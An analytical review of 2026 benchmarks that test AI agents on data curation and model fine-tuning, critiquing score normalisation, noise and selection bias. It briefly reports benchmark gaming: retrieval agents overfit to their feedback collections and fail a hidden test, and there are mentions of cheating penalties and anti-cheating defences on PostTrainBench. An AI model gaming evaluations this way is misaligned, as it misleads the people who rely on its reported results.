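In June, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, presented Curation-Bench. The agent receives a pool of training data and writes a script that selects examples from it. A fixed program checks the selection for copies of test questions, trains the model and returns the scores, and the agent revises its script. If $\pi$ is the agent's data policy, meaning the rule its script applies to the pool $D$, the score is

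$$S(\pi) = E\big(T(M_0, \pi(D))\big), \qquad |\pi(D)| \le B$$

Here $M_0$ is the starting model, $T$ the training procedure, $E$ the set of tests and $B$ the largest number of examples allowed. Since only $\pi$ varies, a difference between two scores comes from the data or from chance.

The main experiment uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, so the results may not carry over to text-only models. Each agent had ten attempts per session, and its best attempt counted. The scores are averages over eight target benchmarks.

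| How the examples were chosen | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 28.8 |
| At random, average of ten runs | 10,000 | 31.9 |
| At random, best of ten runs | 10,000 | 32.5 |
| ICONS, a published selection method | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands | 10,000 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| At random | 100,000 | 33.7 |
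| ICONS | 100,000 | 34.5 |
| The whole pool | 665,000 | 37.1 |

Two of these agents matched the published method, ICONS, within ten attempts, but the table doesn't show that Claude beat it. The random selections had a standard deviation of 0.3. With that much variation, the best of ten equally good datasets would score about 0.5 above their average, so Claude's 0.4 lead over ICONS could be due to chance. Kang and colleagues also ran LESS, which estimates how much each example would help on the target benchmarks. It used about as much compute as ten attempts by an agent and scored 33.6.

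The agents rarely crashed, but they didn't explore much. In one session, Claude first balanced the sources in the pool and left out text-only examples, scoring 33.06. It then tried examples with the longest answers, which scored lower. The remaining eight attempts changed only how many examples it took from each source, such as 2,250 instead of 1,875, and the best reached 33.74. Across sessions, 27% of Claude's attempts moved to a new kind of policy.

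Listing possible strategies in the instructions raised the share of new kinds of policy to 43% but did not improve the best score. Kang and colleagues then required Claude to pick a published method for every attempt, explain why it applied and adapt it to the data. The share rose to 67%. In the most successful session, Claude selected examples on which the model had a high loss, then dropped those with the very highest loss because their answers were probably garbled. This dataset scored 34.9, more than ICONS achieved with ten times as many examples.

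That comparison rests on the best result. The average with the requirement was 34.0, only 0.3 above the average without it, and the standard deviation was 0.8. Another set of instructions had Claude write down an observation and a hypothesis, with evidence, before each change. Poorly reasoned small edits fell from 47% of attempts to 9%, but the average score also fell, to 32.9. Claude was giving better reasons for worse datasets. (Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the quality of the reasoning, so those percentages are softer than the scores.)

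### Repairing data, finding negatives and teaching new facts

Selection is only one kind of data work. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, set three tasks, each with its own fixed training program:

- **Tool use.** The agent receives about 40,000 examples of function calls, many of them deliberately corrupted, and builds a training set of up to 16,000. Nobody tells it which examples are wrong or how.
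- **Retrieval.** The agent prepares data for an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that a search query lands near the passages that answer it. The agent has to find "hard negatives", passages that look relevant to a query but aren't, and decide how much to take from each source.
- **New facts.** The agent writes questions and answers from Wikipedia summaries to teach later events to Talkie, a model trained on English text published before 1931.

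The third task uses distillation with an unusual teacher. Two copies of Talkie work on the same question $q$ and answer $y$, but only the teacher also receives the passage $c$ that contains the fact. At each position $t$ of the answer, training reduces

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid c, q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

which measures how far the student's predictions $P_S$ are from the teacher's predictions $P_T$. To match the teacher, the student has to store the fact in its weights.

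Seven language models worked on each task three times, in the same scaffold, with up to 24 hours on one GPU per run. They had to write code or use two small helper models to process the data, rather than go through it example by example themselves. After each round, they saw the score on the target test. Yuan and colleagues then evaluated the best checkpoint on a hidden test with a different kind of question. For Talkie, this test covered facts from before 1930.

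| | Baseline | Expert's data | Agents' data, lowest to highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, target test | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.8–82.0 |
| Tool use, hidden test | 55.2 | 60.2 | 57.3–59.4 |
| Retrieval, target test | 34.4 | 40.6 | 36.2–40.5 |
| Retrieval, hidden test | 31.1 | 34.8 | 26.2–30.2 |
| New facts, target test | 39.1 | 48.4 | 48.4–60.6 |
| Old facts, hidden test | 47.8 | 48.6 | 47.2–50.4 |

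On tool use, the agents recovered nearly all the performance lost to the corruption. The expert's data came from the pool before the errors were added. The seven agents' averages are so close that the target test barely separates them.

In the retrieval task, every agent scored below the expert on the hidden test, as Yuan and colleagues point out. Every agent also scored below the baseline, a random selection with no hard negatives. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average on the target test and the worst on the hidden one. The expert's data improved both scores, so improving on the target test didn't require doing worse on other searches. The agents had apparently fitted their data to the five collections that gave them feedback, and without a hidden test their runs would have counted as successes.

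The agents' largest lead over the expert was on new facts, where Kimi K3 averaged 60.6. The expert's score is a weak baseline because the expert mined the text with keywords and rules, without a language model to write questions. In Kimi's best run, the score rose from 58.9 to 61.5 when Kimi replaced up to ten questions per source with five selected ones and their paraphrases.

Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 forecast the score before each training run after the first. On retrieval, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.64 and 1.55 points, respectively. This is modest evidence that the models understood their changes, because repeating the previous score can also give a close forecast once scores have levelled off. Each model attempted each task only once with forecasting, and in four of these six attempts the best score was below the usual average.

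### Do agents learn from failed attempts?

In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents revise their data. The agents write training data for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a much larger model than those in PostTrainBench, and a shared service trains the model on that data by SFT with LoRA. The agents start with some public repositories or examples but no finished training set. After each attempt, they see the score and a record of what the trained model did. A run may take up to 16 hours and spend up to $500 on training.

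The table shows the trained model's final score in per cent, from one run for each combination of agent and target benchmark. SWE-bench is a target benchmark here, so the trained model has to repair the software.

| Target benchmark | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
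| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The trained model beat the untrained one in 20 of 24 runs. Small differences mean little, because each score in the table is based on at most 100 questions. Sonnet's GPQA model scored 64% when the agent selected it and 52% when Meng and colleagues ran the same questions again.

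The ranking of the agents is just as uncertain, because the Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and the GPT models at maximum. When Meng and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench Verified run with Sonnet at maximum effort, its score rose from 35% to 52%, which is more than the gap between the best and worst agents in that row.

Meng and colleagues report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs, and they take this as a sign that agents can use feedback. The count alone doesn't show this, because luck could also produce it. If an agent made five equally good datasets whose scores differed only by luck, the top score would go to a later one four times out of five. Half the runs had five or more valid attempts, so luck alone would make a later attempt the best in roughly two-thirds of runs or more, ignoring ties.

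Their main negative finding has a similar weakness. Of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, 18 ended with a lower score and five with an equal one. No run could have ended higher, because a higher final score would itself have been the best. Still, agents did keep spending after their last improvement, between $24 and $97 on Terminal-Bench.

Individual runs are more informative. Sonnet's first eight valid attempts at AIME scored at most 15%, half the untrained model's score, so training on its data made the model worse. The ninth scored 55%. A 40-point jump is too large to be luck, but it isn't clear which change in the data caused it.

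### Judging a training task without training

A training run gives one score for a whole dataset and can't show which examples helped. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, a separate benchmark with the same name, score a single piece of training data and leave out the training. The agent receives an existing task, such as debugging a program or processing a warranty claim, and a record of six attempts at it by DeepSeek V4 Pro. It has 45 minutes to write a new task of the same kind, including a program that checks the answer. The score is

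$$\text{score} = \text{gate} \times \text{difficulty} \times \text{quality}$$

The gate is 0 if the task has a disqualifying fault, such as a checker that accepts wrong answers or a plot that only renames the old one, and 1 otherwise. The difficulty is 1 if DeepSeek solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. A task that a model always or never solves gives GRPO no learning signal, as in the example of eight wrong answers. The quality depends on how many of the decisions that DeepSeek found difficult in the old task recur in the new one, with full marks at 60%.

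No agent averaged more than 0.184 out of 1. The agents generally aimed at the right weaknesses, but between 75% and 85% of their new tasks were too hard or too easy. Chance accounts for little of this, since a task that DeepSeek solves half the time would fall outside the difficulty range only one time in eight.

Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes instead of 45. An agent has to have DeepSeek try its task to find out how hard it is, which takes time. The cost of the agent's own model calls per usable task hardly changed, at $11.88 and $12.62. The low scores are therefore due more to a lack of time than a lack of ability. Luo and colleagues say they have not tested whether training on such tasks would correct the weaknesses.

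### Can agents build a reinforcement-learning pipeline?

All of these data benchmarks either fix the training method or leave out training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the method instead in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*. They argue that existing benchmarks are largely static and that agents can do well on them with SFT alone, without building a reinforcement-learning system.

The reason is probably the task format. On a static benchmark such as GSM8K, the model answers each question once, so the agent can easily find or generate solutions for SFT. In an interactive task, each action changes what the model sees next. A model trained only to imitate flawless examples may not recover from its first mistake, whereas reinforcement learning can use the model's own attempts, including the bad ones.

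Reinforcement learning also takes more engineering. The agent has to connect the model to the environment, let it act, record each sequence of actions (a rollout), compute the reward, update the weights, and repeat with the updated model. Chen and colleagues set six tasks on three levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one below. The lowest level has static training with rewards computed by rules. The highest requires online reinforcement learning, in which the agent's software keeps collecting new rollouts during training.

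At least one agent built a pipeline that worked very well, raising a model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 on ALFWorld, where a model types commands to do household chores in a simulated home. The agent began with SFT and continued with GRPO on online rollouts. This order makes sense because, at a success rate of 6%, about 61% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success to learn from, even if every chore were equally hard.

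This success did not extend to the other tasks. On DeepSearchQA, the gain was 2.75 points, within the noise of the evaluation. Online reinforcement learning produced the best final model only on ALFWorld. Supervised methods produced the best models on the other tasks, and SFT similarly dominates the runs on PostTrainBench. Within one scaffold, replacing the language model behind the agent changed the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points.

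Agents on Agent^2 RL-Bench could still use SFT. If an agent's best result came from SFT, the agent may have been unable to make reinforcement learning work, or it may have judged correctly that SFT would improve the model more within the budget. Chen and colleagues record every submission and code revision, which can help distinguish a broken reinforcement learning pipeline from one the agent never tried to build.

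### What a fixed setup gains and loses

The clearest benefit of testing one kind of work alone is that it rules out some explanations for a difference in scores. If two agents get different scores on Curation-Bench, the difference can't be due to a better learning rate. The same is true of Yuan and colleagues' three tasks. RSIBench-Data isolates data work less completely, because its agents also choose some training settings and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the reasoning and the sequences of actions for all of them. Luo and colleagues object that the score therefore doesn't isolate the agent's ability to write data.

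The choice of helper model also affects scores on Curation-Bench. In an extension of the main experiment, Claude could have another model rewrite the examples it selected. After ten attempts, Claude reached 34.1 with Qwen3.5-9B as the helper and 32.8 with Gemma3-4B. This 1.3-point gap is larger than the gap between Claude and Kimi as agents in the main experiment.

A fixed setup can also have a hidden fault. In a side experiment, Meng and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 train a copy of itself for SWE-bench Pro. The unmodified model scored 33%, and the trained versions scored between 8% and 21%. As a check, the agent then trained the model for one step on a single short example, with a learning rate so low that the weights hardly changed. This version scored only 22%. Bad data can't explain that drop. It may have been chance, since the test had only 100 tasks, or the way the service ran modified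 models may have lowered all their scores. Meng and colleagues instead suggest that the model was already too capable, and the agent not capable enough, for training to help.

Testing one part alone doesn't always make runs cheaper or shorter, either. On Luo and colleagues' benchmark, a 45-minute attempt cost between $0.50 and $5.77 in the agent's model calls, plus the cost of evaluation. But the median run on RSIBench-Data cost $62.51 for training alone, about twice the maximum GPU cost of a PostTrainBench project, because the model is much larger. A run on Yuan and colleagues' benchmark may use a GPU for 24 hours, compared with ten on PostTrainBench.

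An agent tested on only one part of the work can't decide where its effort would help most. On Curation-Bench, ten attempts with 10,000 examples each mean training on 100,000 examples in total. Training once on 100,000 random examples, without an agent, gives 33.7, the same as Claude's average. Training on the whole pool would give 37.1, more than any selection achieved. Careful selection is still worthwhile if the small dataset will be used many times, or if no more data is available. But an agent on Curation-Bench can't weigh selection against training on more data, because each attempt is limited to 10,000 examples.

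The value of data also depends on the training method. A task that a model solves once in six attempts suits GRPO, but with SFT, a harder task with a well-explained answer might teach the model more. An agent that can choose both the data and the training method has to consider them together, and it could be good at choosing each separately but still combine them badly.

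## How is a fine-tuned model turned into a score for the agent?

An agent that chooses both the data and the training method hands in one model, so benchmark designers have to judge all its choices by that model's results. These results are on different scales for different tasks. On FT-Bench, for example, 0.5 is the best score any agent has reached on clinical notes, but a model could get 0.5 on film reviews by guessing. To compare agents across tasks, designers relate each result to the scores of the starting model and a stronger reference model. The final number therefore depends heavily on which models they pick for the comparison.

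### FT-Bench: the share of a gap

Ma and colleagues use a normalised gain for each task:

$$G = \frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

The reference is Qwen3-235B, which gets no fine-tuning for the task. A gain of 0% means that the agent did not improve its small model, and 100% means that the small model matches the reference.

On CS-Bench, TREX raised the model's score from 0.532 to 0.581, and the reference scores 0.853. The gain is 0.049 / 0.321, or 15% of the gap between the starting score and the reference. On ACI-Bench, where the task is writing clinical notes, TREX raised the score from 0.205 to 0.502, and the reference scores only 0.240. The gain is 0.297 / 0.035, or 849% of the gap.

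The improvement on ACI-Bench is six times as large as the one on CS-Bench, but the normalised gain is 56 times as large because the denominator is tiny. ACI-Bench measures word overlap, and Qwen3-235B had probably never learned the expected wording, whereas TREX had 335 sample notes to learn from. If the reference had scored 0.250 instead of 0.240, the gain would have been 660%, even if TREX had done nothing differently. On HoC, the cancer abstracts, TREX improved the model by 0.435, which is more than on ACI-Bench, but the normalised gain is 238%.

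SST-2 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 117% gain is only about 25 more correct sentences out of 1,821, while the 15% gain on CS-Bench is about 84 more correct answers out of 1,711. Ma and colleagues sensibly report the tasks one by one. The average gain over all ten would be 193%, with 44% of that coming from ACI-Bench alone.

### PostTrainBench: weights from the same gap

Rank and colleagues combine their seven target benchmarks into one weighted average. They first average an agent's results on each benchmark over the four base models. The weight of benchmark $i$ is the inverse of the gap between the official instruct models and the base models, scaled so that the seven weights add up to 1:

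$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For function calling (BFCL), the gap is 85.0 − 1.5 = 83.5 points, so its inverse, $w$, is 0.0120. Dividing this by the sum of the seven inverses, 0.1606, gives BFCL a weight of 0.075, the smallest of the seven. The table shows the same calculation for every benchmark and applies the weights to Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original tests. The last column is the weight times the improvement over the base models.

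| Target benchmark | Base | Official instruct | Weight | Claude Opus 4.6 | Share of gap closed | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 29.2 | 0.226 | 5.0 | 12% | 0.75 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 70.2 | 0.090 | 7.8 | 9% | 0.59 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 85.0 | 0.075 | 75.9 | 89% | 5.55 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 36.2 | 0.225 | 25.5 | 61% | 3.82 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 87.0 | 0.094 | 41.0 | 31% | 1.93 |
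| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 43.3 | 0.184 | 18.8 | 28% | 1.71 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 71.5 | 0.106 | 24.7 | 20% | 1.26 |

The base models' weighted average is 7.54. Adding the 15.61 points in the last column gives 23.15, which matches the published 23.2 apart from rounding. BFCL accounts for 36% of the gain despite its small weight.

Rank and colleagues describe the weights as favouring harder benchmarks, those where official training helps less. That is true of the weight on a single percentage point. But multiplying each weight by its own gap gives the same number every time, 6.2 points. The score can therefore be rewritten as

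$$\text{score} = 7.5 + 43.6 \times \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} \frac{s_i - s_i^{\text{base}}}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

This score is FT-Bench's normalised gain averaged over seven benchmarks, with the official instruct models as the reference. The gaps are large enough to avoid extreme values like 849%. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap on average, although its score of 23.2 is 45% of the official models' 51.1. BFCL has a large effect on the average because it is the only benchmark where Opus 4.6 came close to the official models.

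GPQA contributes the next largest part of the score, 3.82 points, but these points are hard to attribute to scientific knowledge. The trained models got 25.5%, and random guessing in the right format would get 25%. Nearly all of the 3.82 points could come from teaching the models to answer in that format.

Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, takes the aggregate as a measure of broad competence in post-training rather than performance on any single task. For the 2026 agents in the original tests, that reading is too generous. Without BFCL's contribution, the top five agents score between 16.9 and 17.9, and Opus 4.6 is no longer first. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trails it by 3.5 points on the full score and by 0.1 without BFCL. (Penalties for cheating probably account for some of the low BFCL scores.)

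### PostTrainBench-Lite: a floor and a ceiling

OpenAI introduced a cheaper version, PostTrainBench-Lite, in the system card for GPT-5.6. As *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes it, the agent has five hours for each of 12 projects, which pair three base models with AIME, BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval. The score for each project is

$$r = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{instruct}} - s_{\text{base}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

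The clamp sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. This prevents any single project from dominating the average, as ACI-Bench would on FT-Bench without the clamp.

The ceiling hides how far an agent gets beyond the official model. In the original tests, an agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, where the official version gets 84%, but the clamp gives both results a score of 1. The floor hides damage, because an agent that ruins a model gets the same 0 as one that returns it unchanged. The floor also rewards good luck without penalizing bad luck. Suppose an agent has taught a model nothing. With 30 AIME problems and a gap of 27.5 points, the agent scores 0.12 if the model happens to solve one more problem than before, and 0 if it solves one fewer.

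As of version 1.1, the full benchmark also has a floor, so a model that does worse than its base model receives the base model's score. The original results can't have followed this rule throughout, since Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 7.2, below the untrained models' 7.5. The floor has little effect on strong agents' scores but makes weak agents look better than they are.

An average of clamped scores can also hide a complete failure. RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B, an agent trained on records of other agents' fine-tuning work, scored 53.3 out of 100 on Lite, the average of 95.1 on BFCL, 69.5 on GSM8K, 48.6 on HumanEval and 0 on AIME. Its score on the full benchmark was only 29.95, but the two results nearly agree because 29.95 is 51% of the way from the base models' score to the official models' score.

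### What the untrained models can already do

The base models scored 7.5 when Rank and colleagues tested them with the unfamiliar chat template, and 18.1 with no template and a few worked examples in the prompt. This rise of 10.6 points, with no change to the weights, is two-thirds as large as the gain Opus 4.6 achieved by training the models.

Even with examples in the prompt, the untrained models scored only 1.7% on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. On the other six benchmarks together, the untrained models with examples contributed 18.0 points to the score, against 17.5 for the models that Opus 4.6 had trained. They were clearly ahead on GSM8K (45.0% against 41.0%) and HumanEval (31.5% against 24.7%). Outside function calling, then, the models trained by Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original tests, did about as well without examples as the untrained models did with them.

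Examples are only part of the explanation. Rank and colleagues included ten in every GSM8K prompt, and the base models still scored only 20.4% with the chat template. Most of the rise to 45.0% on that benchmark probably comes from removing the template.

A score measured from 7.5 mixes the easy gains from learning a format with other gains. Starting the scale at 18.1 would separate them better. Later agents have made real progress by that standard. In the conference version of their paper, Rank and colleagues report a best score of 27.9. BFCL could supply at most 7.5 of those points, so at least 20.4 came from the other six benchmarks, more than the 18.0 that prompting achieves.

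### Official models and human experts as yardsticks

The official instruct models are at the top of PostTrainBench's scale. They are hard to match because their developers used thousands of GPU hours, according to Rank and colleagues, while an agent has ten. They are easier to beat on a single test because the developers needed an all-round model, while the agent can use all its time on that test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for Google's own version, but Google was not specifically trying to do well on BFCL. A fairer comparison would be with an experienced engineer who had the same GPU, time limit and single target, but PostTrainBench has no such baseline.

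FT-Dojo has a human baseline, but it is weak. Li and colleagues had researchers with more than five years' experience fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by hand for all 13 tasks. On seven of them, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. Those seven include all four chemistry tasks, and accuracy at editing molecules fell from 22.2% to zero. On AIME, both versions scored zero.

The experiment's rules explain some of this. The researchers could make only two training runs per task, one to explore and one to refine, and they cleaned the data with hand-written rules. FT-Agent averaged almost nine rounds per task and could have GPT-5 write the missing reasoning. On those seven tasks, researchers free to submit the untouched model would have done so. That makes the untouched model a better baseline than the researchers' results, and FT-Agent mostly beat it too.

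### Two problems out of fifteen

Li and colleagues call their AIME result the most striking one, because FT-Agent reached 13.3% while every baseline scored zero. The test has only 15 problems, so FT-Agent's model solved two, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 40%. If two equally good models took this test and solved two problems between them, there would be a 24% chance that a given one of them had solved both. If all three baselines, which solved none in 45 attempts, are included in the comparison, that chance falls to about 6%. FT-Agent's model probably did learn some competition mathematics, but two correct answers are too few to show how much.

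The chart-drawing task has 25 test questions. Li and colleagues report a 50% relative improvement over OpenHands, from 24% to 36%, which means nine working charts instead of six.

Small tests also have an outsized effect on PostTrainBench's total. AIME has only 30 problems but the largest weight. If each of the four trained models solves one more AIME problem, the agent's overall score rises by 0.75 points, the same increase that a ten-point rise on BFCL would give. Opus 4.6 gained only one problem per model on AIME.

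Even the large tests have too few questions to reliably separate models with close scores. Rank and colleagues count GPQA among the cases where an agent beat an official model. The agent's Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%, a difference of about nine answers on 448 questions, which could easily be due to chance. Rank and colleagues also picked this case out of hundreds of runs, which makes a lucky result more likely.

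### Running the same agent again

An agent's result can change when it repeats a project, because it may find a different dataset or run into a different bug. Across three runs of each leading agent, Rank and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.8 to 4.5 points in the overall score.

| Agent | Overall score | Standard deviation | BFCL | Standard deviation on BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 1.8 | 75.9 | 17.8 |
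| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 1.1 | 62.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 52.5 | 40.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 2.4 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 | 2.5 | 30.8 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 17.1 | 4.5 | 61.7 | 26.1 |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by 1.8 points. An average of three runs is steadier than a single run by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, which puts the uncertainty of this difference at

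$$\sqrt{\frac{1.8^2}{3} + \frac{2.4^2}{3}} \approx 1.7$$

The lead is hardly larger than that, so another three runs could well reverse the order. But the gap between Opus 4.6 and the untrained models is far too large to be due to chance. The spread can't be estimated for the agents that ran only once.

The standard deviations on BFCL are very large because runs tend to succeed or fail outright. GPT-5.1 Codex Max has a mean of 30.8 and a standard deviation of 50.8. Three runs would give these figures if two stayed at the base score of 1.5 and one reached 89.4, near the top, in which case no run scored close to the mean.

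In a separate comparison of reasoning settings, Rank and colleagues give GPT-5.1 Codex Max the same score of 19.7, but with a deviation of 8.3 instead of 2.5. The 8.3 is probably a misprint. If the spread on each benchmark describes a single project, the overall deviation should be about 2.3. The table with the 8.3 also contains impossible times, such as 86 minutes and 89 seconds.

The total score varies less between runs than the scores for individual base models. The RSI-Dojo team ran GPT-5.5 through the benchmark with a different scaffold setup and a weaker GPU and got 27.8, close to the official 27.2. For Qwen3-4B alone, however, the two results were 34.6 and 29.6. The team also reports that its own agent scored 29.95, compared with 29.52 for GLM-5.2. That difference of 0.43 is too small to show that either is better, because repeated runs typically differ by several times as much.

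### The best of 20 rounds

Reporting only the best of up to 20 rounds raises TREX's score even if no round is better than another. The same happens with the best of ten datasets on Curation-Bench. If 20 models are equally good and their measured scores differ only by luck, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score is on average about $1.87\sigma$ above the models' true level.

On GTA, the tool-use task, the starting model scores 0.582 on 229 questions. Luck gives a score of that size a standard deviation of

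$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.582 \times 0.418}{229}} \approx 0.033$$

so the best of 20 models that had learned nothing would be expected to score about 0.06 too high. TREX's reported improvement on GTA is 0.070, for a normalised gain of 50%. TREX also counts the best of several variants in each round, and among 60 models the expected excess is 0.076. The real bias is probably smaller, because models trained from the same starting point tend to get the same questions right, and their scores vary less than those of independent models. Still, much of the GTA gain could be luck. The jump from 0.462 to 0.897 on HoC could not.

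Designers can avoid this bias by choosing the best round on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Ma and colleagues could have done this for the seven tasks with a validation set, but they don't say which set they used to select the best-performing round. For three tasks, including GTA, the appendix to the TREX paper lists only test questions. Yet Ma and colleagues say the agent studies its model's failures on the validation set, and they used GTA to measure how much this helps. Either the appendix omits a validation set for GTA, or TREX studied its model's failures on the test questions.

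FT-Dojo keeps the validation and test sets separate and publishes both scores, which shows the effect of selection. FT-Agent's accuracy on the finance exams was 75.0% on the validation questions and 67.5% on the test, and at editing molecules it fell from 62.2% to 53.3%. On chart drawing, it rose from 20% to 36%. Over the 12 tasks with one main measure, the test score was lower by an average of 0.8 points, so selection did little harm in these runs. On a set of 25 charts, the choice of questions mattered far more than selection did.

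## How well do agents fine-tune models now?

Claude Opus 4.8 has an official score of 33.8 on version 1.1 of PostTrainBench, compared with 7.5 for the untrained base models and 51.1 for the official instruct models. The best agent in March 2026 scored 23.2. Agents have therefore gone from closing about a third of the gap between the base and instruct models to closing about 60% of it, but the rules changed during that time and the gains are very uneven.

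### From 9.9 to 33.8

The first three scores in the table come from the March paper by Rank and colleagues. The other four are official results reprinted in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*.

| Agent | Version | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | original | 9.9 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | original | 23.2 | 36% |
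| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 27.2 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 32.0 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 | 33.8 | 60% |

Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic's Sonnet rose from 9.9 to 16.4 and its larger model, Opus, rose from 17.1 to 23.2, a gain of about six points each. OpenAI's models showed no clear rise from GPT-5.1 Codex Max to GPT-5.4 in the same tests. Rank and colleagues take the rise from 9.9 to 23.2 within roughly six months as a sign that the gap may close faster than expected, but that comparison is between the older Sonnet and the newer Opus, so it reflects a difference in model size as well as a new generation.

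The change in scores from the original version to version 1.1 is harder to interpret. Version 1.1, from July 2026, has stronger defences against cheating, which should lower some scores. It also has the floor that gives a damaged model its base model's score, which can only raise scores. None of the four agents listed for version 1.1 took part in the original tests.

Much of the apparent seven-point improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 may come from differences in test conditions rather than the models. RSI-Dojo tested GPT-5.4 with the version 1.1 scoring, extra written guidance for the agent and useful datasets already on the machine, and the model scored 26.2 instead of 20.2. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 in the same setup, only 1.6 points more. It is also possible that the guidance helped GPT-5.4 more than GPT-5.5.

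The original results give better evidence of progress. A single agent that matched the best result any of the 22 agents achieved in March on each target benchmark would have scored 27.2 with the official weights. This standard favors the March agents because it takes the luckiest result for every target, but GPT-5.5 now reaches it on its own, and Opus 4.8 is 6.6 points above it.

The order at the top is less certain, because Opus 4.8 leads Kimi K3 by 1.9 points and repeated runs of one agent can differ by that much. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, so the top score of 33.8 probably understates what the best agents can do.

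### The same agents on four base models

An agent's total is an average over four base models, and its results differ widely between them. The table's "with examples" column gives each untrained model's score when the prompt contains a few worked examples. These scores use PostTrainBench's weighting of the results that Rank and colleagues report for each model. The agents' scores are the official ones for version 1.1.

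| Base model | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.7 | 18.4 | 25.3 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 29.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.3 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.5 | 14.9 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 44.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.6 | 10.3 | 26.6 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 30.8 | 46.6 |

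After GPT-5.5 worked on Qwen3-4B for ten hours, the model scored barely higher than the untrained version did with a few examples in its prompt. Even that small gain may come entirely from the function-calling test, BFCL, where the untrained model solves nothing and a model that solved 90% would earn 6.7 points. If the trained model did that well on BFCL, it did worse on the other six benchmarks combined than the untrained model with examples.

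Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, however, beat prompting on Qwen3-4B by 12 points. This gain is hard to explain by formatting alone, though function calling could account for more than half of it.

Training adds far more to Gemma-3-4B, between 16 and 20 points over prompting, because Gemma had more to learn. With examples in the prompt, the untrained Qwen3-4B solves 74.4% of the GSM8K word problems and 67.7% of HumanEval, while Gemma solves 6.0% and 0.5%. The two models are about the same size, so a score for fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model means little unless we know which model was used.

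### Higher scores outside the official list

Two models have scores above 33.8, both from other sources. RSI-Dojo measured 36.4 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This isn't an official result, because RSI-Dojo used a weaker GPU than the rules specify and gave its agents more help. But GPT-5.5 scored almost the same in this setup as in the official one, so DeepSeek would probably also do well under official conditions. DeepSeek did best with SmolLM3-3B, which it brought to 40.7, compared with 44.8 for the official SmolLM3.

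MiniMax itself reported the other score, 37.1 for MiniMax M3, in June. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks M3 first on its PostTrainBench leaderboard, but lists no other models there. M3's predecessor, M2.5, scored 9.5 in the original tests, so the new score would be nearly four times as high.

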